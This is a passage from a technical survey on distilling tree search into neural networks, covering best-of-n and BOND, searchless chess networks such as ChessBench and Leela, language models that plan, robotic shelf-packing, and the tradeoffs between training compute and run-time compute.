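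With five simulations per move, the modified version clearly beat the original, mostly because it replaced visit counts with π̄ as the training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target made no noticeable difference. A smaller gain remained from using π̄ to select moves inside the search, where positions deep in the tree still receive few visits.

### Best-of-n as the simplest search

A language model can run a much simpler search by drawing n outputs for a prompt, scoring each with a reward model, and keeping the best. A reward model is a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. This method, called best-of-n, has no tree and scores only finished outputs, so one can write down exactly how it changes the model's behavior.

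Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derived the distribution of the selected output. Let u(y) be the probability that a fresh output from the original model scores no higher than y. If ties never happen, an output wins when the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. So the selected output has the distribution

π_n(y) = n · u(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · π_ref(y),

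where π_ref is the original model. At n = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely as before, while an output of median quality becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The formula also gives the divergence of best-of-n from the original model:

KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = average of [ log n + (n − 1) log u ], taken over selected outputs.

The winner's u falls below any value t with probability tⁿ, which makes the average of log u equal to −1/n. Therefore

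KL(π_n ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Sessa and colleagues credit this closed form to earlier work by Hilton and by Beirami and colleagues. It gives a divergence of 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 at n = 16 and 4.55 at n = 256. These values depend only on n, not on the prompt or the reward model. The divergence is smaller if the original model often repeats itself, and zero if it always gives the same answer.

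Best-of-n solves the same kind of problem as AlphaZero's search. Its distribution is the policy that maximizes

E[log u] − (1/(n − 1)) · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The score is now the logarithm of an output's rank, and the penalty is again a divergence from the original model, but with its arguments swapped. The weight on the penalty falls as n grows, just as AlphaZero's λ falls as the number of simulations grows. Rank doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, and its logarithm penalizes bad outputs more than it rewards excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both features make the method less likely to exploit flaws in the reward model.

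### Matching best-of-n in one sample

Best-of-n with n = 16 generates 16 outputs for every answer. BOND (best-of-n distillation) trains the model so that a single sample follows the best-of-n distribution. There are two natural ways to measure how far the model is from that target.

The forward divergence, KL(π_n ‖ π), is easy to reduce by running best-of-n on the original model and training the new model on the winners, as in ordinary supervised training. This encourages the new model to cover everything that best-of-n might select, which can spread its probability too widely. Reducing the backward divergence, KL(π ‖ π_n), involves sampling outputs from the new model, estimating each one's rank by comparing it with samples from the original model, and applying reinforcement learning with the logarithm of the rank as the reward. This concentrates the new model on outputs that best-of-n favors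 and can reduce its variety.

BOND minimizes a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. In a summarization test with n = 8, equal weights reduced both. They also raised the ranks of the model's outputs about as much as the backward divergence alone did, and more than the forward divergence alone did.

Large n also makes training harder, because each winner requires n samples and small errors in the estimated rank grow when raised to the power n − 1. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeating best-of-n with a small n. The best of two outputs that are each already the best of two is the best of four, so M rounds of best-of-n amount to best-of-nᴹ, and four rounds of best-of-2 give best-of-16. The model therefore trains toward the best-of-2 distribution of an anchor, a copy of itself that slowly follows its updates. In the summarization test, runs with a fixed n stopped improving,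 sooner for smaller n, while the iterated version kept improving.

The practical version takes one sample from the model and two from the anchor for each prompt. The model's output gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores worse than both anchor samples and 0 otherwise. An output of median quality scores worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, the logarithm of its rank, one half. On Google's Gemma 7B model, this version achieved a higher reward for a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method run at four penalty settings. Google also used it to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

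BOND closely resembles expert iteration, with best-of-2 as the expert. One difference is that BOND has no counterpart to z. AlphaZero keeps updating its value estimates from finished games, whereas BOND's reward model stays fixed as the policy moves away from its initial outputs. A higher reward in these experiments therefore shows that the distillation worked, but is only partial evidence that the answers improved. Sessa and colleagues also note that setting n too high eventually over-optimizes the reward model.

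### Turning search records into reasoning

The target can also include the reasons for a choice. Some methods train a language model on an entire search written out as text, including dead ends and backtracking. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used only selected parts of the search. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on four board games, including Connect 4 and a simplified Othello, and ran 50 simulations per decision. For each position, they kept the chosen move, one alternative with many visits, and a likely reply from the opponent. They replayed these lines under the game's rules, discarded records that failed, and turned the rest into short written explanations ending in the chosen move.

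They tested two ways to train on these explanations. The first trained the model to write them out. In the second, on-policy self-distillation, a frozen teacher model sees the explanation while the student sees only the position. The student writes its own answer, and training moves its prediction at each word toward the teacher's, so the student learns from the situations its own writing leads to.

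Molfetta and colleagues then measured performance on mathematics, which was not in the training data. As a control, they repeated the self-distillation with a teacher that followed simple fixed rules instead of searching. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Writing out search explanations | Self-distillation, rule-based teacher | Self-distillation, search teacher |
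|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 48.3 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 74.9 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 12.5 points with the search teacher, but it gained 9.8 with the rule-based teacher, which did no search. For the other models, the gains from the two teachers differed by at most half a point. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore seems to come from practice at answering structured questions, and little of it from the search.

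Search mattered more in games the models hadn't trained on. The smallest model's win rate rose from 15 percent to 45 percent with the search teacher and to 35 percent with the rule-based teacher. Both versions of Qwen3-8B also won more often with the search teacher, while Llama's win rate was the same with either. Many of these rates are multiples of 5 percent, which would fit about 20 games per model, so a ten-point gap may be a difference of two games.

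The training method also mattered. When Qwen3-8B with thinking on was trained to write out the explanations, its win rate in new games fell from 53.7 to 16.4 percent, and the share of its attempted moves that were legal fell from 100 to 30.6 percent. With self-distillation on the same records, its win rate rose to 62.7 percent and all its moves were legal. The smallest model also lost its early gains after longer training on written explanations.

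The language model learns from the search but never contributes to it, so the experiments don't test whether repeated rounds of search and distillation would raise the limit on performance, as they did in Hex.

### Keeping several actions in robotics

In robotics, copying only the chosen action can weaken the next round of search. A robot policy often learns from recordings that pair each observation with the one action the demonstrator took, even when others would have worked. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so the recordings rarely include two good actions for the same observation. A policy that memorizes them will propose the same action every time for a given observation, so best-of-n has no alternatives to compare.

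In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. To address it, they ask the demonstrator for k actions from exactly the same state. This requires a simulator that can reset between attempts, or a planner that computes actions without moving the robot.

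They explain the benefit of more actions per state with a bound. Let W be the average distance by which one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Then

W(policy, demonstrator) ≤ W(policy, stored actions) + W(stored actions, demonstrator).

If a policy memorizes its data, the first term on the right is almost zero. The remaining error comes from how poorly the stored actions represent the demonstrator, and usually only a larger k reduces it.

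One experiment used a synthetic task with four separate groups of valid actions and varied k, the number of actions per observation, while keeping the dataset at 1,000 pairs. With one action per observation, all of the policy's valid outputs fell into a single group, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 found almost nothing new. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, the policy spread its outputs evenly over all four groups. In a simulated truck-unloading task, ten samples from a policy trained on several actions per state reached three of the four possible grasps in one example, while ten samples from the standard policy all chose the same grasp. At equal dataset size, the more varied policy also did substantially better in best-of-n search and expert iteration.

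The advantage depends on data being scarce. When the synthetic dataset grew to 100,000 pairs, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others, because it could learn the alternatives from similar observations.

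## How strong a distilled network is without its search

One can measure how much of a search's strength distillation transfers by having the network play without the search. Chess suits this test because engines can play thousands of games against each other under the same conditions. Researchers report the results as Elo ratings, in which only differences are meaningful. A 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64 percent, and a 400-point lead means about 91 percent.

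### ChessBench

Ruoss and colleagues built a dataset called ChessBench to see how closely a feed-forward network can approximate Stockfish. For each position in their 10 million human games, Stockfish 16 supplied a win percentage for the position, a win percentage for every legal move, and a best move. The move values alone number 15.3 billion. Each kind of label gives a different prediction target and a different policy:

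- **Action values.** The network predicts a win percentage from a position and a move, and the policy plays the legal move that scores highest.
- **State values.** The network takes only a position. The policy uses the rules to work out the position after each legal move, evaluates them all, and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- **Behavioral cloning.** The network predicts Stockfish's move directly, and the policy plays the most probable legal move.

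The main networks predict action values. They have 9, 136 and 270 million parameters and earned ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 in a tournament among engines. Their teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move, was rated 2711, so it would score about 91 percent against the largest network. On 10,000 chess puzzles, the largest network solved 95.4 percent and the teacher 99.8 percent. Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the network's score.

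Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points, but doubling the size from there added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks on better labels, which took Stockfish ten times as long to compute, but puzzle accuracy stayed at about 84 percent. They leave open whether more scale would close the gap.

The network also needed some help to finish games. Many moves in a winning position have a predicted win percentage near 100, so the policy can switch between winning plans without completing one. In games against people and bots, when the top five moves all scored above 99 percent and Stockfish agreed, the program used Stockfish's search to choose among them.

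### Why 2895 is on another scale

The 270-million-parameter network also reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz games on the website Lichess. This doesn't show that the student is stronger than its teacher, which was rated 2711, because the teacher's rating comes from the engine tournament and an Elo rating only describes results within one pool of players. Against a pool made up mostly of bots, the same network had a rating of 2299, and Ruoss and colleagues fixed their tournament scale to that number.

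"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" suggests three possible reasons why the network's Lichess rating is almost 600 points lower against bots than against humans. People often resign lost positions, so the network doesn't have to finish the game. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so ratings in the two pools may not be comparable. Bots may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

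Ratings differ between pools of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a chess network that plays in a requested style, rates the 270-million-parameter network at 2505 against Stockfish and the 136-million-parameter one at 2584, reversing their order. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them at classical time controls, where players have hours to think. Apart from online blitz, the only games against people they found on record were a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a network from Leela Chess Zero, the open-source successor to AlphaZero, won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

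### The same network with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues also ran AlphaZero and Leela in three ways. The policy network alone plays its most probable move. The value network alone evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best evaluation. The full system runs 400 simulations of tree search.

| System | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations |
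|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Ruoss and colleagues call both network-only versions searchless, but the value version compares candidate moves at run time. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe it as emulating a search of depth one. The 270-million-parameter network also picks its moves this way, so its rating of 2299 is that of a one-step search. Only the policy networks in this comparison are purely amortized.

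In the table, one step of comparison adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, and tree search adds another 478 and 440. These comparisons are fairly clean because each system's outputs were trained jointly. The comparison between prediction targets in ChessBench is less clean. In small networks trained on 40 million labels each, the action-value and state-value policies beat behavioral cloning by about 250 points. Some of that gain comes from comparing moves at run time, but Ruoss and colleagues mostly attribute it to the labels, because a single best move discards Stockfish's evaluations of the other moves. The Hex networks that learned from visit counts had a similar advantage over those that learned only from chosen moves.

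Even without tree search, the 270-million-parameter network took an average of 57 milliseconds per move, about half the 116 milliseconds that Leela took for 400 simulations on the same chip. Leela with search was also 559 points stronger. Leela's policy network alone took only 4 milliseconds.

The gap between a network's strength with and without search grows with the length of the search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a network rated 1658 from its policy alone and 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A much smaller network distilled from the final model reached 2873 with the same number of searches, 378 points lower. In Go, DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero rated the raw network at 3055 and the full system at 5185 with five seconds per move. Go and chess ratings aren't comparable, but a 2,130-point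 gap means the raw network would almost never beat the full system.

### Newer searchless networks

Policy networks have since become much stronger. Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer with 243 million parameters on 500 million Leela self-play games, in which a search of 600 positions had chosen each move. Its policy rated 2347 in a single forward pass, 48 points above the largest ChessBench network, with about a thirtieth of the computation. Much of the improvement came from learning a separate relationship for every pair of squares. The ChessBench networks instead read the board as a line of text, in which the two ends of a long diagonal are far apart.

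*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further and rated a new Leela network at 2374 when it plays from its policy and 2466 when it plays from its value estimates, each with an error of nearly 40 points. The paper fixed its scale to the ChessBench network's rating of 2299, so its ratings are roughly comparable with those in the table above. The new policy rates 44 points below the older Leela's value network, a difference about as large as the error, and almost 500 points below the older Leela with 400 simulations. The better-distilled network also improved the full engine, which uses search, by over 100 points, and the engine went on to beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer chess cup.

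Miłosz and colleagues asked whether training on search results is itself holding these networks back. A search's visit counts are only a rough guide to which move a player without search should choose. That player also reaches different positions from the ones in the training games. They started with a strong Leela network and fine-tuned it on games it played against itself without search. For a move from position s to s′, the training signal was

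A = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s),

where v is the estimated score, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, for the player about to move. Say the network gives its position 0.5 and the opponent's next position 0.4. Then A is 0.1, and training raises the probability of that move. A penalty of β · KL(π_base ‖ π) keeps the new policy π from abandoning moves that the original network π_base considered promising.

The best version gained 16.6 ± 8.3 points, scoring 52 percent over 1,000 games against the original. Some of the gain is probably luck, because this version was the best of many configurations. The experiment ran for only 2,000 training steps, so it doesn't rule out larger gains, but it gives no evidence that imitating search had made the network hundreds of points weaker.

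The weaknesses of a single pass are clearer in forced checkmates. The original network found 99.9 percent of mates in one move, 92.6 percent of mates in three and 58.0 percent of mates in five. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77 to 81 percent. But solving puzzles is a different skill from winning games. Training a version directly on puzzles raised its overall puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 96.8 percent but lowered its rating by about 258 points.

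*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trains a diffusion model to predict a game's future moves together with the next one. Trained on 10,000 games, the model rated 653 points above a transformer that predicted only the next move and 542 above a tree search with 100 simulations. The tree search was a weak opponent because it improved on the plain policy by only 111 points, and in a stronger set of networks from the same study it added just 2. In that stronger set, the network trained on state values rated 389 points below the policy, so the search probably gained little because its evaluator was poor.

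A strong policy network without search can also match a weaker network that uses it. *CHSM8* compares its networks with ChessLFM, a 2026 chess model whose rating rises from 1687 to 2001 with search, which takes about thirty times as long per move. Using only one pass per move, the *CHSM8* networks score over 90 percent against ChessLFM when it plays without search and between 48 and 60 percent when it plays with search.

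### One language model, two kinds of search

Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024), in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, added search to a language model in two ways. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer from scratch on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position, the model lists legal moves with a predicted win probability for each, then gives the best move. It can also write out the position that follows a move, so one model provides move suggestions, value estimates and a simulation of the game. The model rated 2923 on their chess scale, about the same as the ChessBench network's 2926.

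In external search, a separate program runs a tree search that calls the model at each new position:

1. The model writes the new position, its legal moves and their values.
2. The program converts the values of the top moves into probabilities and mixes in a small uniform chance for every legal move, so that it can still explore the others.
3. The program takes the highest move value as the value of the position and passes it back up the tree.
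4. If the model's output breaks the required format, the program assigns that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it afterward.

Only Hex uses a game engine, because the model hadn't learned to track the board well enough there. The table gives ratings at each search budget, on a separate scale for each game. Zero on each scale is the rating of a plain tree search with random playouts.

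| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1367 | 1278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1435 | 1377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1542 | 1432 | 428 | 1002 |
| 500 | 1592 | 1506 | 445 | 1048 |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 1561 | 499 | not tested |
| 2,000 | 1707 | 1602 | not tested | not tested |

In chess, 2,000 simulations added 340 rating points, with each doubling beyond the first 100 adding about 60. Connect Four gained more from its first 100 simulations than chess did from 500, but the Connect Four and Hex baselines use a cruder way of turning the model's predictions into a score, which may inflate the initial gains in those games. Schultz and colleagues caution that their conversion to standard chess ratings, which puts the strongest version at 3209, isn't accurate for the versions that use search, because they are too slow to play at the time controls those ratings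 assume.

In internal search, the model writes out the whole search in a single call, with no outside program running it. Schultz and colleagues built small game trees, using Stockfish for the chess values, and wrote each tree out as text. The text lists the top moves, follows each one to the replies, and carries the resulting values back to the starting position. They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 40 percent search text and 60 percent its earlier training data. The prompt specifies how many moves to consider at each position (the breadth) and how far ahead to look (the depth).

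The model learned a search procedure that used its own predictions as the evaluator. Its chess rating rose as it was asked for larger searches, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. In a sample of 5,980 positions, 99.6 percent of its search trees had the right shape. In one example, the model first ranked a losing move highest, but after writing out the three leading lines one step further, it switched to the only winning move, a capture.

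The internal version still had trouble finishing games. It hadn't learned the quickest wins from its training records, so the testers stopped a game once either side had a decisive advantage. Both approaches relied on game engines to label the training data. Schultz and colleagues note that it is unclear how to build a good value function for ordinary conversation, where no such engine exists.

### Packing a shelf

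*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distillation could remove the need for search on a physical task. A robot must move several objects from a table onto a shelf, and a careless early placement can leave no room for a later object. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations of moving one object at a time, with no examples of packing a whole shelf.

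Saha and colleagues ran tree search in a physics simulator, with the policy proposing grasps and placements. Because placements are continuous, the search can't list them all. It proposes new actions at a state visited N times only if that state has fewer than 2 · N^0.3 branches, so promising states gradually receive more options. They then trained the policy on the feasible actions from the search and a value network on the share of explored endings that succeeded. They repeated the search and training twice.

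On 15 shelf-packing tasks held out from training, the policy alone succeeded on 2 (13.3 percent) at the start, 3 (20.0 percent) after one round of distillation and 7 (46.7 percent) after two. Distillation helped, but the number of tasks is small.

At every round, the robot did better when it sampled several actions and carried out the one the value network scored highest. With the first-round policy, this raised success from 20.0 to 40.0 percent, and replacing only the value network with the second-round one raised it to 66.7 percent. The final policy and value network together reached 80.0 percent. Saha and colleagues describe the finished system as running without search, meaning that it uses no tree or simulator, though it still runs best-of-n over single actions.

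The training method helps explain why the value network mattered so much. The policy learned from every feasible action the search had tried, including those that led to failure. This kept its proposals varied and improved later searches, but the value network had to rank them. A policy trained to copy only the best actions might have done better on its own but given the next round of search fewer options. On a real robot, the final system packed the shelf in two of three trials, while the starting policy failed all three.

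### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays well in a single pass might still work through future moves in its layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) tested this by altering a Leela policy network's internal activity one square at a time. The square of the best move two turns ahead had an unusually strong influence on the current choice. A probe, a small model trained to read information from a network's activity, identified that later move with 92 percent accuracy in positions where the network favored a single line. There are similar signs in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In 2024, Taufeeq and colleagues showed that a recurrent network, which can repeat its computation before acting, solved more levels when it had extra steps to compute before its first move. In 2025,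 Bush and colleagues read planned box pushes from the activity of such a network and changed its behavior by editing them. Training can therefore produce internal representations of future actions that affect the present one. The chess network might compare several lines and pick the one with the highest value, or it might recognize a familiar winning sequence as a whole, and the results don't settle which. The Sokoban evidence is stronger because extra computation improves the result, but reading a plan from a network doesn't reveal what objective, if any, the network used to choose it.

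## How much search a unit of training replaces

A chess network that plays in one pass can match a weaker network that searches, so developers can often reach the same strength by training longer or by computing more for each answer. Which option uses less total compute depends on how many answers the system will give and on how much search the extra training replaces.

### When extra training pays for itself

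The rule for when a trained network repays its training also covers a system that trains longer in order to search less. The extra training pays for itself after

(extra training cost) / (run-time cost saved per query)

queries, provided that the answers are equally good. Suppose, with invented prices, that one system costs $1,000 to train and spends $2 on search per query, while another costs $10,000 to train and gives equally good answers for $0.20. The longer training costs $9,000 more and saves $1.80 per query, so it pays off after 5,000 queries. If it saved only 2 cents per query, it would pay off after 450,000.

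*An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) gives a stricter version of the rule, measured in energy. The threshold is infinite if the network saves no energy per problem or if its solutions fall short of a stated quality. The training energy includes failed runs and abandoned prototypes, because counting only the final model can understate the total by a factor of 10 to 100.

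Afifi applied the rule to planning delivery routes for 50 customers. Training used about 105 watt-hours. A conventional solver used about 0.023 watt-hours per problem and the network almost none, so the network used less energy in total after about 4,600 problems. This threshold depends heavily on how long the conventional solver runs. It is about 56,000 problems if the solver stops after one second and about 700 if it runs for two minutes. The 105 watt-hours cover only one training run, so under Afifi's rule a project with many failed runs would have a much higher threshold.

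Other measured thresholds start at about a hundred problems, and some are never reached. *Amortized Molecular Optimization via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a network to design molecules using about 50,000 calls to a scoring program. Including training, the network became more efficient than two search methods after roughly 100 and 150 starting structures. *EnerGNN* (2026) reports thresholds of about 125 and 130 problems on two benchmarks and none on a third, where an ordinary solver was already faster. *Neural Dual Bounds* (2026) trained networks to give a solver better starting points, but only 5 of 30 combinations of problem and network ever offset their training. Two of those five needed about 15,000 and 27,000 queries to do so. Amos warns that training the amortized model often takes more computation than solving the original problems.

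The break-even threshold also has a minimum when the training examples come from the solver that the network will replace. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) points out that a network trained on 1,000 solver runs cannot break even before about 1,000 queries, however fast it is.

Popular language models are far past such thresholds. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report from Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imagine 300 million people each sending one query a day that takes 1,000 forward passes. Over a year, this would use about ten times the computation needed to train a model the size of GPT-3. A developer whose model is used this heavily has good reason to train it for longer if that reduces the computation per answer.

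### Jones's experiment with Hex

Applying the rule requires knowing how much run-time computation a given amount of training replaces. Jones measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using AlphaZero on the board game Hex. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by playing them against one another, 1,024 games per pair. Zero on his Elo scale is perfect play, which the program MoHex achieves on boards up to 9 by 9. The best networks were on par with MoHex.

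Jones first had every snapshot search a tree of 64 nodes per move. In the range where training helped, ten times as much training compute added about 500 rating points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Each one-step increase in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

He then tested snapshots on the 9 by 9 board with trees of 1 to 512 nodes. At a fixed rating, ten times the training compute reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15. This held down to a tree with a single node, which involves no search.

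The exchange is between ratios, so each further step of training takes longer to pay off. The table applies Jones's rate to invented costs.

| Training cost | Run-time cost per query | Queries before the last increase in training pays off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 225 | – |
| 10,000 | 15 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 1 | about 6,400 |

Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and saves a fifteenth as much per query, so the threshold rises 150-fold.

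Jones had expected test-time search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily substitute for the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good answer for only one case, while training has to improve the network over the whole distribution of cases. Training therefore uses far more compute in total than one search, even though a proportional increase in one can replace a similar proportional increase in the other.

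Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, examined how training effort is spread across game positions. In Connect Four, a few positions occur very often and most occur rarely, and AlphaZero's networks evaluated the frequent positions most accurately. Those positions come early in the game and have the most possible continuations, so a classical solver takes far longer on them. Training therefore helped most where search is slowest. This pattern depends on the game. In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, some late positions are also very frequent. Above a certain size, larger networks evaluated these late positions better but the more important early ones worse, and they played worse overall.

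Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended Jones's Hex experiment and found that the amount of search needed to replace training depends on the player's strength. Weak players needed about 40 times more search to make up for a tenfold cut in training, while strong players needed 13 times more search to make up for a cut of about 40-fold. Near perfect play, the tradeoff disappeared. Larger networks alone could not get closer than about 500 rating points to perfect play, so the strongest players needed both a well-trained network and a large search.

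### Estimates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also compared several ways of trading training compute for run-time compute while holding performance constant. The table gives the largest trade they found for each method, in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Method | Systems studied | Training compute | Run-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more data | Language models | 1.2 | 0.7 |
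| Change the size of the tree search | Hex players | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Remove unimportant weights after training | Image models | about 1 | about 1 |
| Sample many answers and check them all | Programming model | 3 | 6 |
| Sample many answers and submit ten | Programming model | 1 | 1.45 |

Overall, they estimate that for most language tasks, one to two orders of magnitude more run-time compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute. The row with six orders of magnitude comes from extending a fitted curve to twice the range of the data, and they have little confidence in it.

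In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimated the rate at which training replaces search for recent models that reason in writing before they answer. He or she compared models with different estimated training compute at a fixed score of 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed to write 1.6 million tokens (word fragments) to reach that score, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but those counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders.

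Counting tokens also overstates how much more search compute the smaller model needs, because each token from a larger model takes more computation. If the model with ten times the training compute is about three times as large, as the usual training recipe suggests, then 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.5 times the compute. The models also differ in age and training method, and the figure comes from one benchmark, so it is a rough check on the earlier estimates. Ruiloba Portilla's finding about limits has broader support. On four benchmarks, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget.

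Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed the training and run-time budgets and asked how best to use them. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and sampling it k times takes about 2Nk for each token of output. Within those budgets, a smaller model can therefore be trained on more text and sampled more times. The standard Chinchilla recipe, named after a DeepMind model, uses about 20 training tokens per parameter and doesn't account for run-time compute.

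Within the same two budgets, smaller models trained on far more text did better on all eight tasks. On a word-prediction task, a 37-million-parameter model gave at least one correct answer on 49.9 percent of questions, compared with 27.3 percent for the best model that followed the standard recipe, a 455-million-parameter model. The run-time budget allows about 27 samples from the small model and two from the large one. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and both kinds of model had some scores below 2 percent. The measure also counts a question as solved if any sample is correct, which assumes the correct one can be identified.

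### The dispute over reinforcement learning

These estimates mostly concern pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), argued that compute spent on this stage replaces much less compute at run time. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute at run time raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. The charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, and the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so it would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more at run time.

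Ord found a similar slope for the later model o3, which was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. He argues that such gains were affordable only because reinforcement learning started from a very small base.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that when a model can already solve a task with enough run-time compute, using more of that compute is often the more efficient way to improve. It objects that Ord read his slopes off a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers. Ord found a version of the o1 charts with the compute ratios marked, so the small number of points is a bigger concern than the scale. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. In one comparison, an improved training recipe had more than twice the slope of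 a common one, though that comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did.

That comparison comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such experiments. They model the score R after compute C as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Recipes had different ceilings. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer, for example, raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. On a curve like this, the exchange rate worsens as the score approaches its ceiling, so no single ratio holds throughout. But *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a curve with a ceiling and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute both fit its data. The range of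 compute in such experiments may be too narrow to tell them apart.

Epoch AI also disputes Ord's conclusion that high run-time costs will persist. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability level falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. To score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 wrote 5 million that December at about a third of the cost. Some of the decline comes from distilling large models into small ones, and Epoch AI notes that distilled models seem more brittle and may perform better on benchmarks than in use. Falling costs counter Ord's economic argument, but his ratio could still hold because run-time compute could remain the better purchase each year.

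### Why the two ratios are compatible

A tenfold increase in pretraining compute seems to replace a 10- to 100-fold increase in run-time compute, while a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute seems to replace only about a threefold increase. These figures are compatible because pretraining and reinforcement learning start from different amounts of compute. For example, according to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

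Suppose that pretraining took 100 units and reinforcement learning 3.75, and that Jones's rate from Hex holds for pretraining and Ord's rate for reinforcement learning. The table gives the extra units of training needed to replace a given factor of run-time compute.

| Run-time compute replaced | Extra pretraining | Extra reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 155 | 30 |
| 15 times | 900 | 840 |
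| 100 times | about 4,900 | about 37,500 |

Reinforcement learning takes less compute than search to achieve small gains, but far more to achieve large ones. The rates come from different systems, so only this pattern is informative.

Ord estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the step between successive GPT models, would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. He gets this by squaring 1,000, the factor by which he says run-time compute must grow to match a 100-fold increase in training. He credits that factor to Jones and to Villalobos and Atkinson, but 1,000 is the top of Villalobos and Atkinson's range, and Jones's rate of 15 times the run-time compute per tenfold increase in training gives only 225. Squaring 225 lowers the estimate to about 51,000. That increase is still impractical for a developer whose reinforcement learning already uses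 as much compute as pretraining, but the estimate is very sensitive to the rate.

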